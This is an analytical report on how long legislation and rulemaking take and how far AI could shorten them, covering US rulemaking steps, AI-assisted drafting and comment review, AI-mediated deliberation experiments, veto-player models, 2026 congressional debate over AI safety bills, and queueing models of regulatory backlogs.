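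The Assembly adopted the next amendments in June 2024, after about two years of negotiation, and they took effect for most states in September 2025. They introduced a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The United States rejected them. These amendments are the most useful comparison for the Pandemic Agreement, because the same organisation negotiated both texts in the same years in response to the same pandemic. The amendments became binding more than a year before the Agreement could open for signature. The comparison somewhat overstates the opt-out system's advantage, since governments dealt with the most divisive issue, sharing pathogens and vaccines, in the Agreement. WHO's constitution also limits regulations of this kind to listed health matters, such as preventing the international spread of disease and the safety of biological products in international trade.

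| Procedure | Example | Adoption to effect | Can a state opt out? | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Faster phase-out, 1990 | 8 months | No | The list of chemicals covered |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Novichok agents, 2019 | 6 months | No | The basic bans |
| Tacit acceptance in shipping | Security code, 2002 | 19 months | Yes | The main articles and general provisions |
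| International Health Regulations | 2024 amendments | 16 months | Yes | Matters outside the constitution's list |

All these times start at adoption, so they leave out the negotiations. The Novichok change took 13 months to be approved and another six to take effect. An opt-out also weakens a rule when the state that rejects it is the one where the hazard is most likely to emerge. The Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons schedules avoid this problem, but a state that dislikes their procedures can still withdraw or refuse to join.

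The Pandemic Agreement can be updated by a slow route or a fast one. For an ordinary amendment, the parties need six months' notice and either consensus or, as a last resort, a three-quarters vote. Two-thirds of the parties must then accept the amendment, which takes effect 90 days later and only for those that accepted it. For annexes on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters, Article 28 lets the parties choose an opt-out procedure, under which an annex, or a change to one, binds every party that doesn't reject it within six months. If the parties treated the list of pathogens as a scientific matter, they could use this faster route to add a new pathogen. They can't use it until the Agreement is in force.

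## Sorting the steps of lawmaking by whether AI can shorten them

How much time AI could save in lawmaking depends on how much of the process is work AI can do faster, rather than fixed waiting periods required by law or decisions people have to make. A US major rule is the easiest case to sort because its steps follow a standard order.

| Step | Group | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to regulate | Decision | Agency leaders' priorities |
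| Reviewing the evidence | Work | Reading and analysis, sometimes new experiments |
| Drafting the rule and its cost-benefit analysis | Work | Staff time |
| White House review of the proposal | Decision | Normally up to 90 days |
| Public comment | Fixed wait | Usually 60 days |
| Reading and answering comments | Work | How many there are and how hard they are to answer |
| Settling the final text | Decision | Agreement among officials |
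| White House review of the final rule | Decision | Normally up to 90 days |
| Delay before the rule takes effect | Fixed wait | 60 days |

The sorting is rough because AI can shorten only part of some steps. It can summarise existing studies of a chemical in an afternoon, but it can't speed up a new animal study. Answering comments is mostly reading and writing, but someone also has to decide whether an objection is right.

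### The legal floor

The fixed waits add up to about four months:

60 days for comment + 60 days before the rule takes effect = 120 days

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main US statute on rulemaking, sets no minimum length for the comment period, but a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The other 60 days come from a 1996 statute, the Congressional Review Act. According to GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026), that period starts once the government's official journal has published the rule and both chambers of Congress have received it.

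White House review adds nothing to the minimum time, because 90 days is the maximum and a reviewer could finish in a day. If both reviews took the full 90 days, the total would be 300 days, or about ten months.

Most estimates of how long rules take stop at publication, so a fair comparison must add the 60-day delay. This raises the Cato Institute's median to 461 days, and the legal floor is 26 percent of that. The floor is 13 percent of Public Citizen's 2.4-year mean. It is only 4 percent of the time OSHA took on its workplace safety standards, so fixed waits explain almost none of the time the slowest rules take.

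Apart from fixed waits, the time goes to work or to waiting for decisions, and the published durations don't separate the two. Suppose a rule takes 36 months, including four months of fixed waits. If 20 months are work and 12 are waiting for decisions, AI that does the work ten times faster cuts the total to 18 months. If only eight months are work and 24 are waiting for decisions, the total falls only to about 29 months.

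Agencies don't always observe the 60-day minimum. GAO found that, of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025, agencies gave 119 less than 60 days' delay without claiming an exception, and 43 of those got less than 30 days. One cause is that Congress accepts new rules only on paper, and agencies told GAO they were unsure what counts as the date of receipt.

### Drafting with AI

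In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter had said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing rules. But one staff member recalled that the document it produced seemed to lack the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

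Meeting its 30-day goal could save the department a lot of time. Suppose a rule takes 36 months, about the average for the department's rules in GAO's 2009 sample, and half of that is spent on the proposal. Cutting those 18 months to one would reduce the total to 19. That is probably too optimistic, because some of the 18 months is presumably spent gathering evidence and getting officials to agree, and drafting faster doesn't replace that work.

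Someone also has to check the draft. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that checking would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves, because the checker must verify every item and look for what the AI left out. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, and the memo contains no measurements. The argument is plausible for a rule that rests on hundreds of studies, but less so for a routine update, where a specialist can spot a mistake quickly. Skerry also says the largest obstacle to finishing rules is corporate and political opposition. If so, most of the time in rulemaking is spent on decisions.

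Courts could undo the time AI saves. An agency has to show a reasoned connection between the evidence and its decision, and *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports warnings from former federal officials that judges may overturn rules made with AI. If AI saves six months on a rule but makes a court 20 percentage points more likely to strike it down, and starting again takes 30 months, the expected saving is zero. How judges will react is still uncertain, and an agency that uses AI only to search documents or check drafts runs much less risk than one that lets it choose the policy.

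### Reading comments, and more comments to read

AI is already part of comment review. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the law professor Cary Coglianese recalls that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. Software now does this quickly. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, *DOCKET*, 2026). Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a rule. A regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency is testing it for summarising comments and drafting replies, according to the National Law Review.

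The time saved probably varies greatly from rule to rule. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and 30.6 million went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In one FCC proceeding with about 25 million comments, their software recovered 88 percent of the links between comments and official responses that an earlier researcher had found. That is good enough for sorting comments, but less reassuring for an agency legally required to answer every significant objection.

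An agency that used AI to predict public comments, instead of waiting for them, could miss much of the opposition to a proposal. Spangher and colleagues had language models comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings and compared the results with the real comments. About 5 percent of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one that a person had made, though a point that no commenter raised can still be a good one. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current ones may do better.

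AI also makes public comments easier to produce. In June 2025, after nearly two years of work, Southern California's air quality agency voted seven to five to reject rules that would have discouraged gas heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agenda items usually get fewer than ten comments. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages.

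The case is weaker evidence about AI than it first appeared. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign, and five replies are too few to reveal much about 20,000 messages. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. The case still shows how few resources an agency may have for checking who wrote to it. Agencies can group identical form letters automatically, but AI can word every letter differently. If an agency reads ten times faster but receives ten times as many distinct letters, it finishes no sooner. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have agencies label mass comments and adopt policies on computer-generated ones.

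### Statutes and treaties

For a US statute, the fixed waits last days rather than months. The president has at most ten days to sign or veto a bill, and the Senate can skip the waits before a vote if no senator objects. AI could help most with analysing amendments and with drafting, which members now do with lawyers in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office.

Most of the other steps are decisions. A single senator can place a "hold" on a bill by telling party leaders that he or she would object to taking it up. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate then typically needs several days and a three-fifths majority to begin debate. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill, so sponsors must do much of the bargaining beforehand. Every two years, an election may replace some of the members sponsors have won over.

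When a legislature has a fixed calendar, the time saved by faster drafting is unpredictable. Suppose it takes up bills on chemicals once a year, and AI gets a bill ready a month earlier. If the bill is equally likely to be ready at any time of year, it has a one in twelve chance of catching an earlier session and passing a year sooner. Otherwise AI saves no time, so the average saving is still one month. But staff who know the date usually work towards it, and they may spend the extra month improving the bill.

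AI can shorten even less of treaty-making. It can translate texts and compare drafts, which might especially help small delegations. The Pandemic Agreement's 30-day wait before entry into force is short compared with the years governments need to settle their dispute over vaccines and ratify the text.

### Can AI help people agree sooner?

A faster statute or treaty would require people to reach agreement sooner. The best-known attempt to help with this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

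1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements of the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system combines the predictions as in a ranked-choice election.
4. Members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised versions, and they vote again.

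*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reported the original experiments, which had 5,734 participants. A little over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards.

The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. But each question still took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, write and vote. If a human mediator would have added five minutes, the machine made the session only about 1.3 times as fast. Longer exercises have the same limit. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes public deliberations in six countries that still took participants about ten hours over two days, even though software moderated the small groups.

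Other experiments tested AI as a facilitator in live discussions, and their results differ. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked. The AI, which was not given the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. With its help, 56.5 percent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 percent without it. Groups exchanged about as many messages with the AI as without it, so it probably didn't speed up their decisions.

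*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 879 people, working in groups of three, divided real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although measured participation did not improve. The AI also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay et al. (2025) found a small improvement in participation. The member who contributed least shared about 0.4 more new facts with an AI facilitator than without one.

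The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Choosing the best candidate had a correct answer that a group could find by pooling its facts, while dividing money among charities depended on the members' values. Lawmaking involves both kinds of question. AI facilitation looks more promising for an expert panel judging whether a chemical is toxic than for legislators deciding who should pay to replace it. Five-minute discussions among strangers are also a poor model of a legislature, whose members answer to voters and parties.

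Having AI agents deliberate in people's place would remove the need for people to read and write. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public platform where agents did this. The agents' opinions resembled each other more when they wrote from what they already knew about their users than when they first interviewed them on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions in the comparison came from interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the agents may have been expressing the model's views more than their users'.

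Some people would also avoid deliberations run by AI. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents who saw little benefit in AI were less willing to join these than deliberations run by humans.

### What the slow steps are for

The fixed waits in rulemaking give people notice. A small company needs time to learn that a proposal exists and to work out what it would cost. The sponsors of the 60-day delay wanted Congress to be able to reject a rule before companies spent heavily to comply. According to GAO, Congress has overturned 42 rules since 1996 under the statute that created the delay.

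Comments also correct errors in proposed rules. Spangher and colleagues found that only 57 percent of proposed provisions survived into final rules, some of them in modified form. Agencies took wording directly from 11 percent of the comments the researchers linked to modified provisions and 26 percent of those linked to newly added ones. Some changes may be concessions to companies rather than corrections, but about 30 percent of comments were technical in some way, which suggests that agencies learn things from them that their own staff didn't know.

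Another reason delay can improve a law is that the facts change while lawmakers argue. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, gives the AI Act as an example of long deliberation producing a better law. If the Act had taken the EU's average of 20 months, the institutions would have signed it in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and it would probably have contained little about general-purpose AI. This argument for delay is weaker when a legislature can easily amend the law later.

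The slow steps also help people accept a decision that goes against them. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its formula for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in many rounds of consultation, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the result. But the change took 20 years, during which patients waited for kidneys under a system that many people considered unfair.

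Some delays could be cut without harming these purposes. Nobody gains notice or influence while a draft sits unread because its reviewer is busy, while a finished rule waits for paper copies to reach Congress, or during the weeks that officials at the Department of Health and Human Services say it can take to process a long rule for publication. AI might even justify shorter comment periods, if it helped people find and understand proposals fast enough that 30 days gave them as good a chance to respond as 60 days do now.

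Faster drafting could weaken public comment even if every comment period stayed the same length. Zerzan told colleagues, "We're flooding the zone." If a union's only analyst had 60 days to answer proposals, she could spend 15 days on each of four, but only a day and a half on each of forty. The union could use AI too, but the models that Spangher and colleagues tested were a poor substitute for its own views. Officials might also miss the problem, because people can be satisfied with a process that serves them badly. In the charity experiments, participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI steered the outcome.

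Public comment is also one of the shorter steps. For a rule that takes four years, dropping a 60-day comment period would save about 4 percent of the time. Agencies could save more time by shortening the periods when a draft waits for someone to act, and they would still hear from the people the rule affects.

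## Telling political disagreement from procedural delay

A bill may wait a year for a vote because too few legislators support it, or because it has plenty of support but no place on the calendar. The published durations look the same either way. Someone choosing a legal route needs to know the difference, because a quicker procedure helps a bill that most legislators want but does little for one they would reject.

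### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the best-known theory of veto players in *Veto Players* (2002). In his theory, each player has a preferred policy and accepts any proposal closer to it than existing law is. The law can therefore change only to a policy that every veto player prefers to existing law.

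Suppose controls on a group of toxic chemicals range from 0 (none) to 100 (a complete ban). The House prefers 40, the Senate 60 and the president 80. If existing law is at 20, the House accepts anything from 20 to 60, because nothing in that range is further from 40 than existing law is. The table shows what the House, the Senate and the president each accept for three versions of existing law.

| Existing law | House accepts | Senate accepts | President accepts | Possible new law |
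|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20–60 | 20–100 | 20–100 | 20–60 |
| 35 | 35–45 | 35–85 | 35–100 | 35–45 |
| 50 | 30–50 | 50–70 | 50–100 | None |

If existing law is at 20, all three want stricter controls, though they might still spend months arguing over whether to settle on 30 or 55. If existing law is at 50, nothing can pass, because the House wants looser controls while the Senate and the president want stricter ones. Any starting point from 40 to 80 leads to the same deadlock, even if all three could vote within an hour.

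The number of veto players matters less than how far apart they are. A fourth player who preferred 55 would change nothing, because that player would accept any change the other three accept. But with existing law at 20, a fourth player who preferred 25 would lower the strictest law that could pass from 60 to 30.

A new hazard can break a deadlock. Suppose the law sets protection at 50 by listing banned chemicals, and AI helps chemists design substitutes that aren't on the list. If the real level of protection falls to 20, all three players now prefer any level between 20 and 60 to the current one, although none of them has changed their mind about how much protection they want. But a president who preferred 10 would still block any tightening.

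### Pivotal voters

The rules of a legislative chamber determine whose votes are decisive. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies this to the president's veto and to the filibuster, the practice of blocking a Senate bill by refusing to end debate.

A simplified example leaves out the House and has 100 senators, who prefer 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 on the same scale. Ending debate takes 60 votes. The 60 senators who want the strictest controls are those from 41 to 100, so a bill to tighten controls needs the vote of the senator at 41. Overriding a veto of that bill takes 67 votes, so it needs the vote of the senator at 34.

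If existing law is at 20 and the president prefers 15, the president will veto any tightening. The senator at 34 would accept anything up to 48, so Congress could still pass a law just below 48 over the veto. If the president supported strict controls, the sponsors would need only the senator at 41, who would accept anything up to 62.

Suppose existing law is at 36. More than 60 senators want stricter controls, but the senator at 34 doesn't, so the veto stands. A large majority can therefore support a change and still fail to make it.

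Curry and Lee (2026) object in *Congress as Problem Solver* to treating negotiation as movement along a fixed line, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiators can also change what a bill covers. In March 2020, for example, Congress passed pandemic relief within weeks by putting both parties' priorities into one bill.

Negotiators can also narrow a bill. After the disputed 2020 election, members of both parties wanted to fix the 1887 law on counting presidential electoral votes, but they disagreed about how. A group of senators left out voting rights and campaign finance, which some Democrats wanted to include, and focused on the old law's flaws. The talks still took more than a year, and the result passed as part of a spending bill in December 2022.

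### What studies of Congress have found

If disagreement causes delay, laws should take longer when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, tested this on important bills from 1949 to 2010, choosing the quarter that got the most coverage in the CQ Almanac, a yearly record of Congress. They counted the days from introduction to final passage, or to the end of the two-year Congress if the bill failed, and analysed these times with a Cox model, as the treaty researchers did.

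Divided government had a statistically significant link to delay. The strength of the president's party in Congress was also linked to delay, but only when the parties were at least moderately polarized. This is good evidence that politics affects timing, because party control changes much more often than the basic procedure does.

Statistical significance alone doesn't show that the delays were long. The sample may also exaggerate the link between disagreement and delay, since a bill that goes through a long, bitter fight probably gets more coverage. But the count restarts whenever supporters reintroduce a failed bill, which could understate the delay.

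Polarization seems to affect the size of laws as well as their number. Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier* describes Clare Brock and Daniel Mallinson's study of budgets and public laws from 1948 to 2020. They measured polarization as the gap between the two parties' average ideological positions in the House. For successive five-year windows, they calculated kurtosis, which is high when most changes are very small and a few are very large.

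As polarization grew, Congress passed fewer laws, but the ones it passed were larger and changed policy more. This is a correlation between trends over the same decades. The trends are measured in overlapping five-year windows, and neighbouring windows share four years, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. If the pattern holds for new hazards, supporters of a rule may have to wait longer and then get it as a small part of a very large bill.

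Curry and Lee think talk of gridlock is exaggerated, given how many pages of law Congress still enacts. The average law of the past 50 years passed the Senate with 77 votes. Curry and Lee also tracked 312 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2024, of which 152 became law. In 54 percent of the successful cases, the majority party dropped contentious parts of its proposal to win over the minority. It won without significant concessions in only 14 percent.

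These figures suggest that bargaining takes up much of the time needed to pass a law. But the average of 77 votes covers only bills that passed. Leaders may never call a vote on a bill with 55 supporters because opponents could filibuster it, so the high average is partly a result of the 60-vote rule.

Another approach is to look at where bills fail. Volden and Wiseman's *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (2024) traces the more than 700 House bills that reached the Senate in each of three Congresses.

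| What happened to House bills in the Senate | 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died with no Senate action | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| Became law on their own | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Became law inside a larger bill | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| Died on the Senate floor | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Other | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Most of these bills died in committee without a hearing, and the share was highest in 2019–2020, when different parties controlled the two chambers. Few got far enough to be filibustered. The filibuster may still have stopped some of them, because a committee chair may ignore a bill that could never get 60 votes. But the chair may also oppose the bill or have no time for it, so knowing where a bill died isn't enough to tell why.

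The Senate's own bills give a better clue. Of those that got past committee, about half died on the Senate floor in 2017–2018 and 37 percent in 2021–2022. The share that became law inside larger bills more than doubled, to 18 percent. Many of these probably had enough support all along and lacked only floor time. Others may have had less support, since members will accept a provision they dislike to get the rest of the package.

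### Congress and AI in 2026

In September 2026, after AI industry leaders warned of extreme risks, members of Congress had little time to respond and disagreed about what to do. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that most members were about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

Republicans controlled both chambers. Their leader in the House, Speaker Mike Johnson, thought that AI companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China if there were a moratorium. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for "decisive congressional action immediately".

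Senate Republicans were less dismissive. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), their leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but didn't know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote and mentioned the tight timetable. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, hoped to hold a markup but wasn't sure the two parties would agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch law.

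Several drafts were available. A June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have made large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. That provision put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their separate bill on testing advanced AI, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

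On September 16, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to skip the usual procedure by asking for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring advanced AI models to have a "kill switch" under the developer's control. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that the requirement would cover search engines and medical software, and suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay.

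Paul's objection was partly about substance and partly about procedure. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that he wanted hearings and a debate before Congress regulated an entire industry. With more time, Congress might have met that demand. But Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for acting on AI. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy had earlier said a broader AI bill would certainly be impossible before the elections, and probably also in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

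Disagreement was probably the main obstacle. Even if members had cancelled their break, they would have faced a Speaker who preferred self-regulation and a president who opposed new rules. The calendar mattered too, partly because it gave Democrats a reason not to compromise. NPR reported that they seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January.

Democrats won both chambers in November. By early December Congress had passed no AI safety law, and Democrats were preparing bills for the new Congress. The bills would require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when developers are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the Senate was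 acting too slowly and proposed a select committee on AI. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

Hickenlooper thought Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. If all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, but eleven to override a veto by Trump. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Democrats could also try to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year.

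### How to diagnose a delay

The following questions can help to show whether a particular rule is late because people disagree or because procedure holds it up.

**Did the same body act quickly on something else under the same procedure?** If so, the procedure allows speed when enough people want it. For example, US agencies finished 61 major rules soon after Congress passed its 2010 laws on finance and health care. The two actions must be similarly difficult, since renaming a post office quickly reveals little about how fast Congress could regulate a toxin. The procedure must also be the same. Congress passed its big 2025 tax law through budget reconciliation, which is exempt from the filibuster, so that law is a poor guide to how fast an ordinary bill can move.

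One way to tell disagreement from delay is to check whether everyone who can block a text accepts it. This is a much harder test than whether the text has sponsors from both parties. In September 2026, Congress had several bipartisan AI bills but none with enough support to pass. A bill that passes one chamber almost unanimously and then waits months for the other to take it up is more likely to be stuck for lack of time. A treaty needs agreement first among the negotiators and then within each country that has to ratify it.

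**Could someone waive the rule that causes the delay, and did anyone try?** Kennedy's request was a clear attempt to waive it, but its failure proves only that one senator objected. Party leaders with 60 votes can still overcome a single objection, and if they don't try, the bill is probably a low priority for them. If nobody asks for a waiver, the evidence is ambiguous, because supporters may have counted the votes privately and given up.

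Suppose 90 senators support a bill on a new nerve agent, the House has already passed the same text, and one senator's objection has held it up for five months. The delay is mostly procedural, and attaching the bill to a larger one might end it. If instead 45 senators support the bill and the others think it would ruin chemical companies in their states, scheduling a vote would only make the bill fail sooner. The sponsors would do better to narrow the bill or offer those companies help with the cost.

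### Where the two causes overlap

Arguably, nobody can fully separate disagreement from procedure, because procedure determines how much agreement a law needs. A bill with 55 supporters in the Senate has enough votes to pass by simple majority but not enough to end a filibuster. Under unanimous consent, every senator has a veto, as does each of the 44 states that must ratify the nuclear test ban treaty.

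Laws that one party passed without the other's help support this argument. Curry and Lee list seven such cases between 2009 and 2025, counting a batch of regulatory repeals as one. In six, the majority used a special procedure that avoids the filibuster. The exception was the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, which passed when Democrats had 59 Senate seats and a few Republican supporters. The majorities presumably felt just as strongly about many other subjects, but had no such procedure for them. Laws passed this way may also be less durable. In 2025 Republicans phased out many of the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had created in 2022.

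Slow procedure can also create disagreement. A long process gives opponents more time to organise, and early supporters may change their minds while sponsors bargain for the last few votes.

Legislators' preferences also shape procedure, since members choose many of their own rules. Senate majorities have removed the 60-vote requirement for nominations, and a majority could do the same for legislation. When a rule blocks a bill that most senators support, the rule may survive because some of those senators value it more than the bill.

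We can still ask what would happen if the rule changed and everyone's views stayed the same. In the example with 100 evenly spread senators, if existing law is at 36, a simple majority would tighten it, so the supermajority rules are blocking the change. If existing law is at 55, most senators don't want to tighten it, so removing the filibuster and the veto would make no difference.

Whether political disagreement or procedure is blocking a bill can change when the membership of Congress changes. In September 2026 an AI safety bill would probably have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority in each chamber, because Republican leaders didn't want one. From January 2027 the same bill might have majority support in both chambers, which would leave the filibuster and the president's veto as the main obstacles.

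## Judging whether the gap between hazards and law widens

Suppose chemists need 24 months of research to make a new toxin usable, lawmakers need 96 months to regulate it, and both start on the same day. Suppose also that AI can make some steps ten times faster, and that those steps take up 90 percent of the research time and 60 percent of the lawmaking time. These numbers are assumptions, and 60 percent is probably generous for a statute. By Amdahl's law, the research then takes 4.6 months and the lawmaking takes 44.

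| | Research (months) | Lawmaking (months) | Gap in months | Gap in research cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 96 | 72 | 3 |
| AI speeds up both | 4.6 | 44 | 40 | 8.7 |
| AI speeds up research only | 4.6 | 96 | 91 | 20 |

If AI speeds up both research and lawmaking, the gap falls from 72 months to 40, because AI saves 52 months of lawmaking and only 19 of research. But measured in research cycles, the time one such project takes, the gap grows from three to nearly nine. A team could therefore finish almost nine more projects, one after another, before the rule on the first took effect.

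Measured in months, the gap widens only if AI saves more months of research than of lawmaking. In this example, cutting lawmaking time by about a fifth would be enough to stop the gap from widening. A statute may not speed up even that much if most of the time is spent waiting for people to agree. Measured in research cycles, the gap widens whenever research speeds up by a larger factor than lawmaking.

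For people at risk from the original toxin, the length of the gap in months matters. The number of cycles in the gap matters more if the rule lists banned compounds by name, because chemists could move on to an unlisted one. It matters less under a broad ban like the Chemical Weapons Convention's.

A gap of the same length can also do more harm if the hazard spreads faster. According to Verfassungsblog, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. A dangerous program that spread as fast as ChatGPT would put far more people at risk in its first year than one that spread as fast as Facebook.

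### When lawmakers wait for the hazard

Lawmakers can start when researchers do only if someone warns them and they act on the warning. If they start once the hazard exists, the gap equals the lawmaking time. In the example, the gap would be 96 months without AI and 44 with it, regardless of how fast the research went. Faster research would increase the number of hazards that have no rule at any given time.

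Little's law, a formula from the mathematics of queues, gives that number:

L = λW

Here λ is the number of hazards that arrive each year, W is the average number of years from a hazard's arrival until a rule on it takes effect, and L is the average number of hazards without a rule at any one time. If two hazards arrive each year and lawmaking takes four years, eight hazards are without a rule at any one time. If ten arrive each year, 40 are without one, although each gap still lasts four years.

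Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved this for queues that are stable in the long run. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains it more simply by noting that anything in a queue is also spending time waiting. Suppose five hazards appear in a decade, and each goes four years without a rule. That makes 20 years of waiting in total. Dividing this total by the decade's ten years gives an average of two open gaps at a time, and dividing it by the five hazards gives an average wait of four years.

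The formula works whatever order lawmakers take the hazards in. It also works for each kind of hazard separately, which is useful because a simple count gives a minor toxin the same weight as a pandemic pathogen. If eight of the ten yearly hazards are broken ciphers and two are pathogens, 32 of the 40 open gaps are for ciphers and eight are for pathogens. Lawmakers could cut the pathogen gaps from eight to two by dealing with pathogens first and regulating each within a year, though the ciphers would probably wait longer.

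AI can shorten every gap and still increase the number open at once. Suppose a field produced two hazards a year before AI, and that number grows in proportion to research speed. With the speedups in the table, the field now produces about 10.5 a year. Lawmaking time falls from eight years to 3.7, so the number of open gaps rises from 16 to about 39. It would stay at 16 only if lawmaking sped up by the same factor as research. This estimate may overstate the growth in hazards, since a field can run out of easy discoveries.

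### When hazards outnumber the laws a legislature can pass

Lawmaking time stays at four years only if lawmakers can keep up. If ten new hazards arrive each year and a legislature can finish laws on only four, the backlog grows by six a year. After ten years, 60 hazards are waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 years if lawmakers take them in order of arrival. The backlog and the delay keep growing as long as arrivals exceed capacity, so Little's original proof, which relies on stable averages, does not apply.

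Delays can become very long even before that. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, hazards arrive at random and lawmakers deal with one at a time, taking a random amount of time over each. The average delay in years is then:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a legislature can pass four laws a year, the delay is six months when an average of two hazards arrive each year, one year when the average is three, and ten years when it is 3.9. Real legislatures work on several bills at once, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a legislature that seems to be coping could fall far behind after a small increase in hazards.

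The backlog can also shrink without faster lawmaking. A legislature could cover dozens of hazards in one statute, and some hazards disappear without a law, for instance when engineers replace a broken cipher.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a backlog of new chemicals to review. Companies must notify it before they make a new chemical for sale, and it has 90 days to review each full notice. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, it has recently received about 200 of these notices a year. If every review took 90 days, Little's law implies that about 50 would be under way at once. In April 2025, 427 were under way, which implies an average review time of about two years.

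Figures from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, are consistent with this. In 2026 it reported that 307 of the 453 chemicals then under review had waited more than a year. But the agency isn't responsible for all the delay. In 136 of the 427 cases in April 2025, it was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

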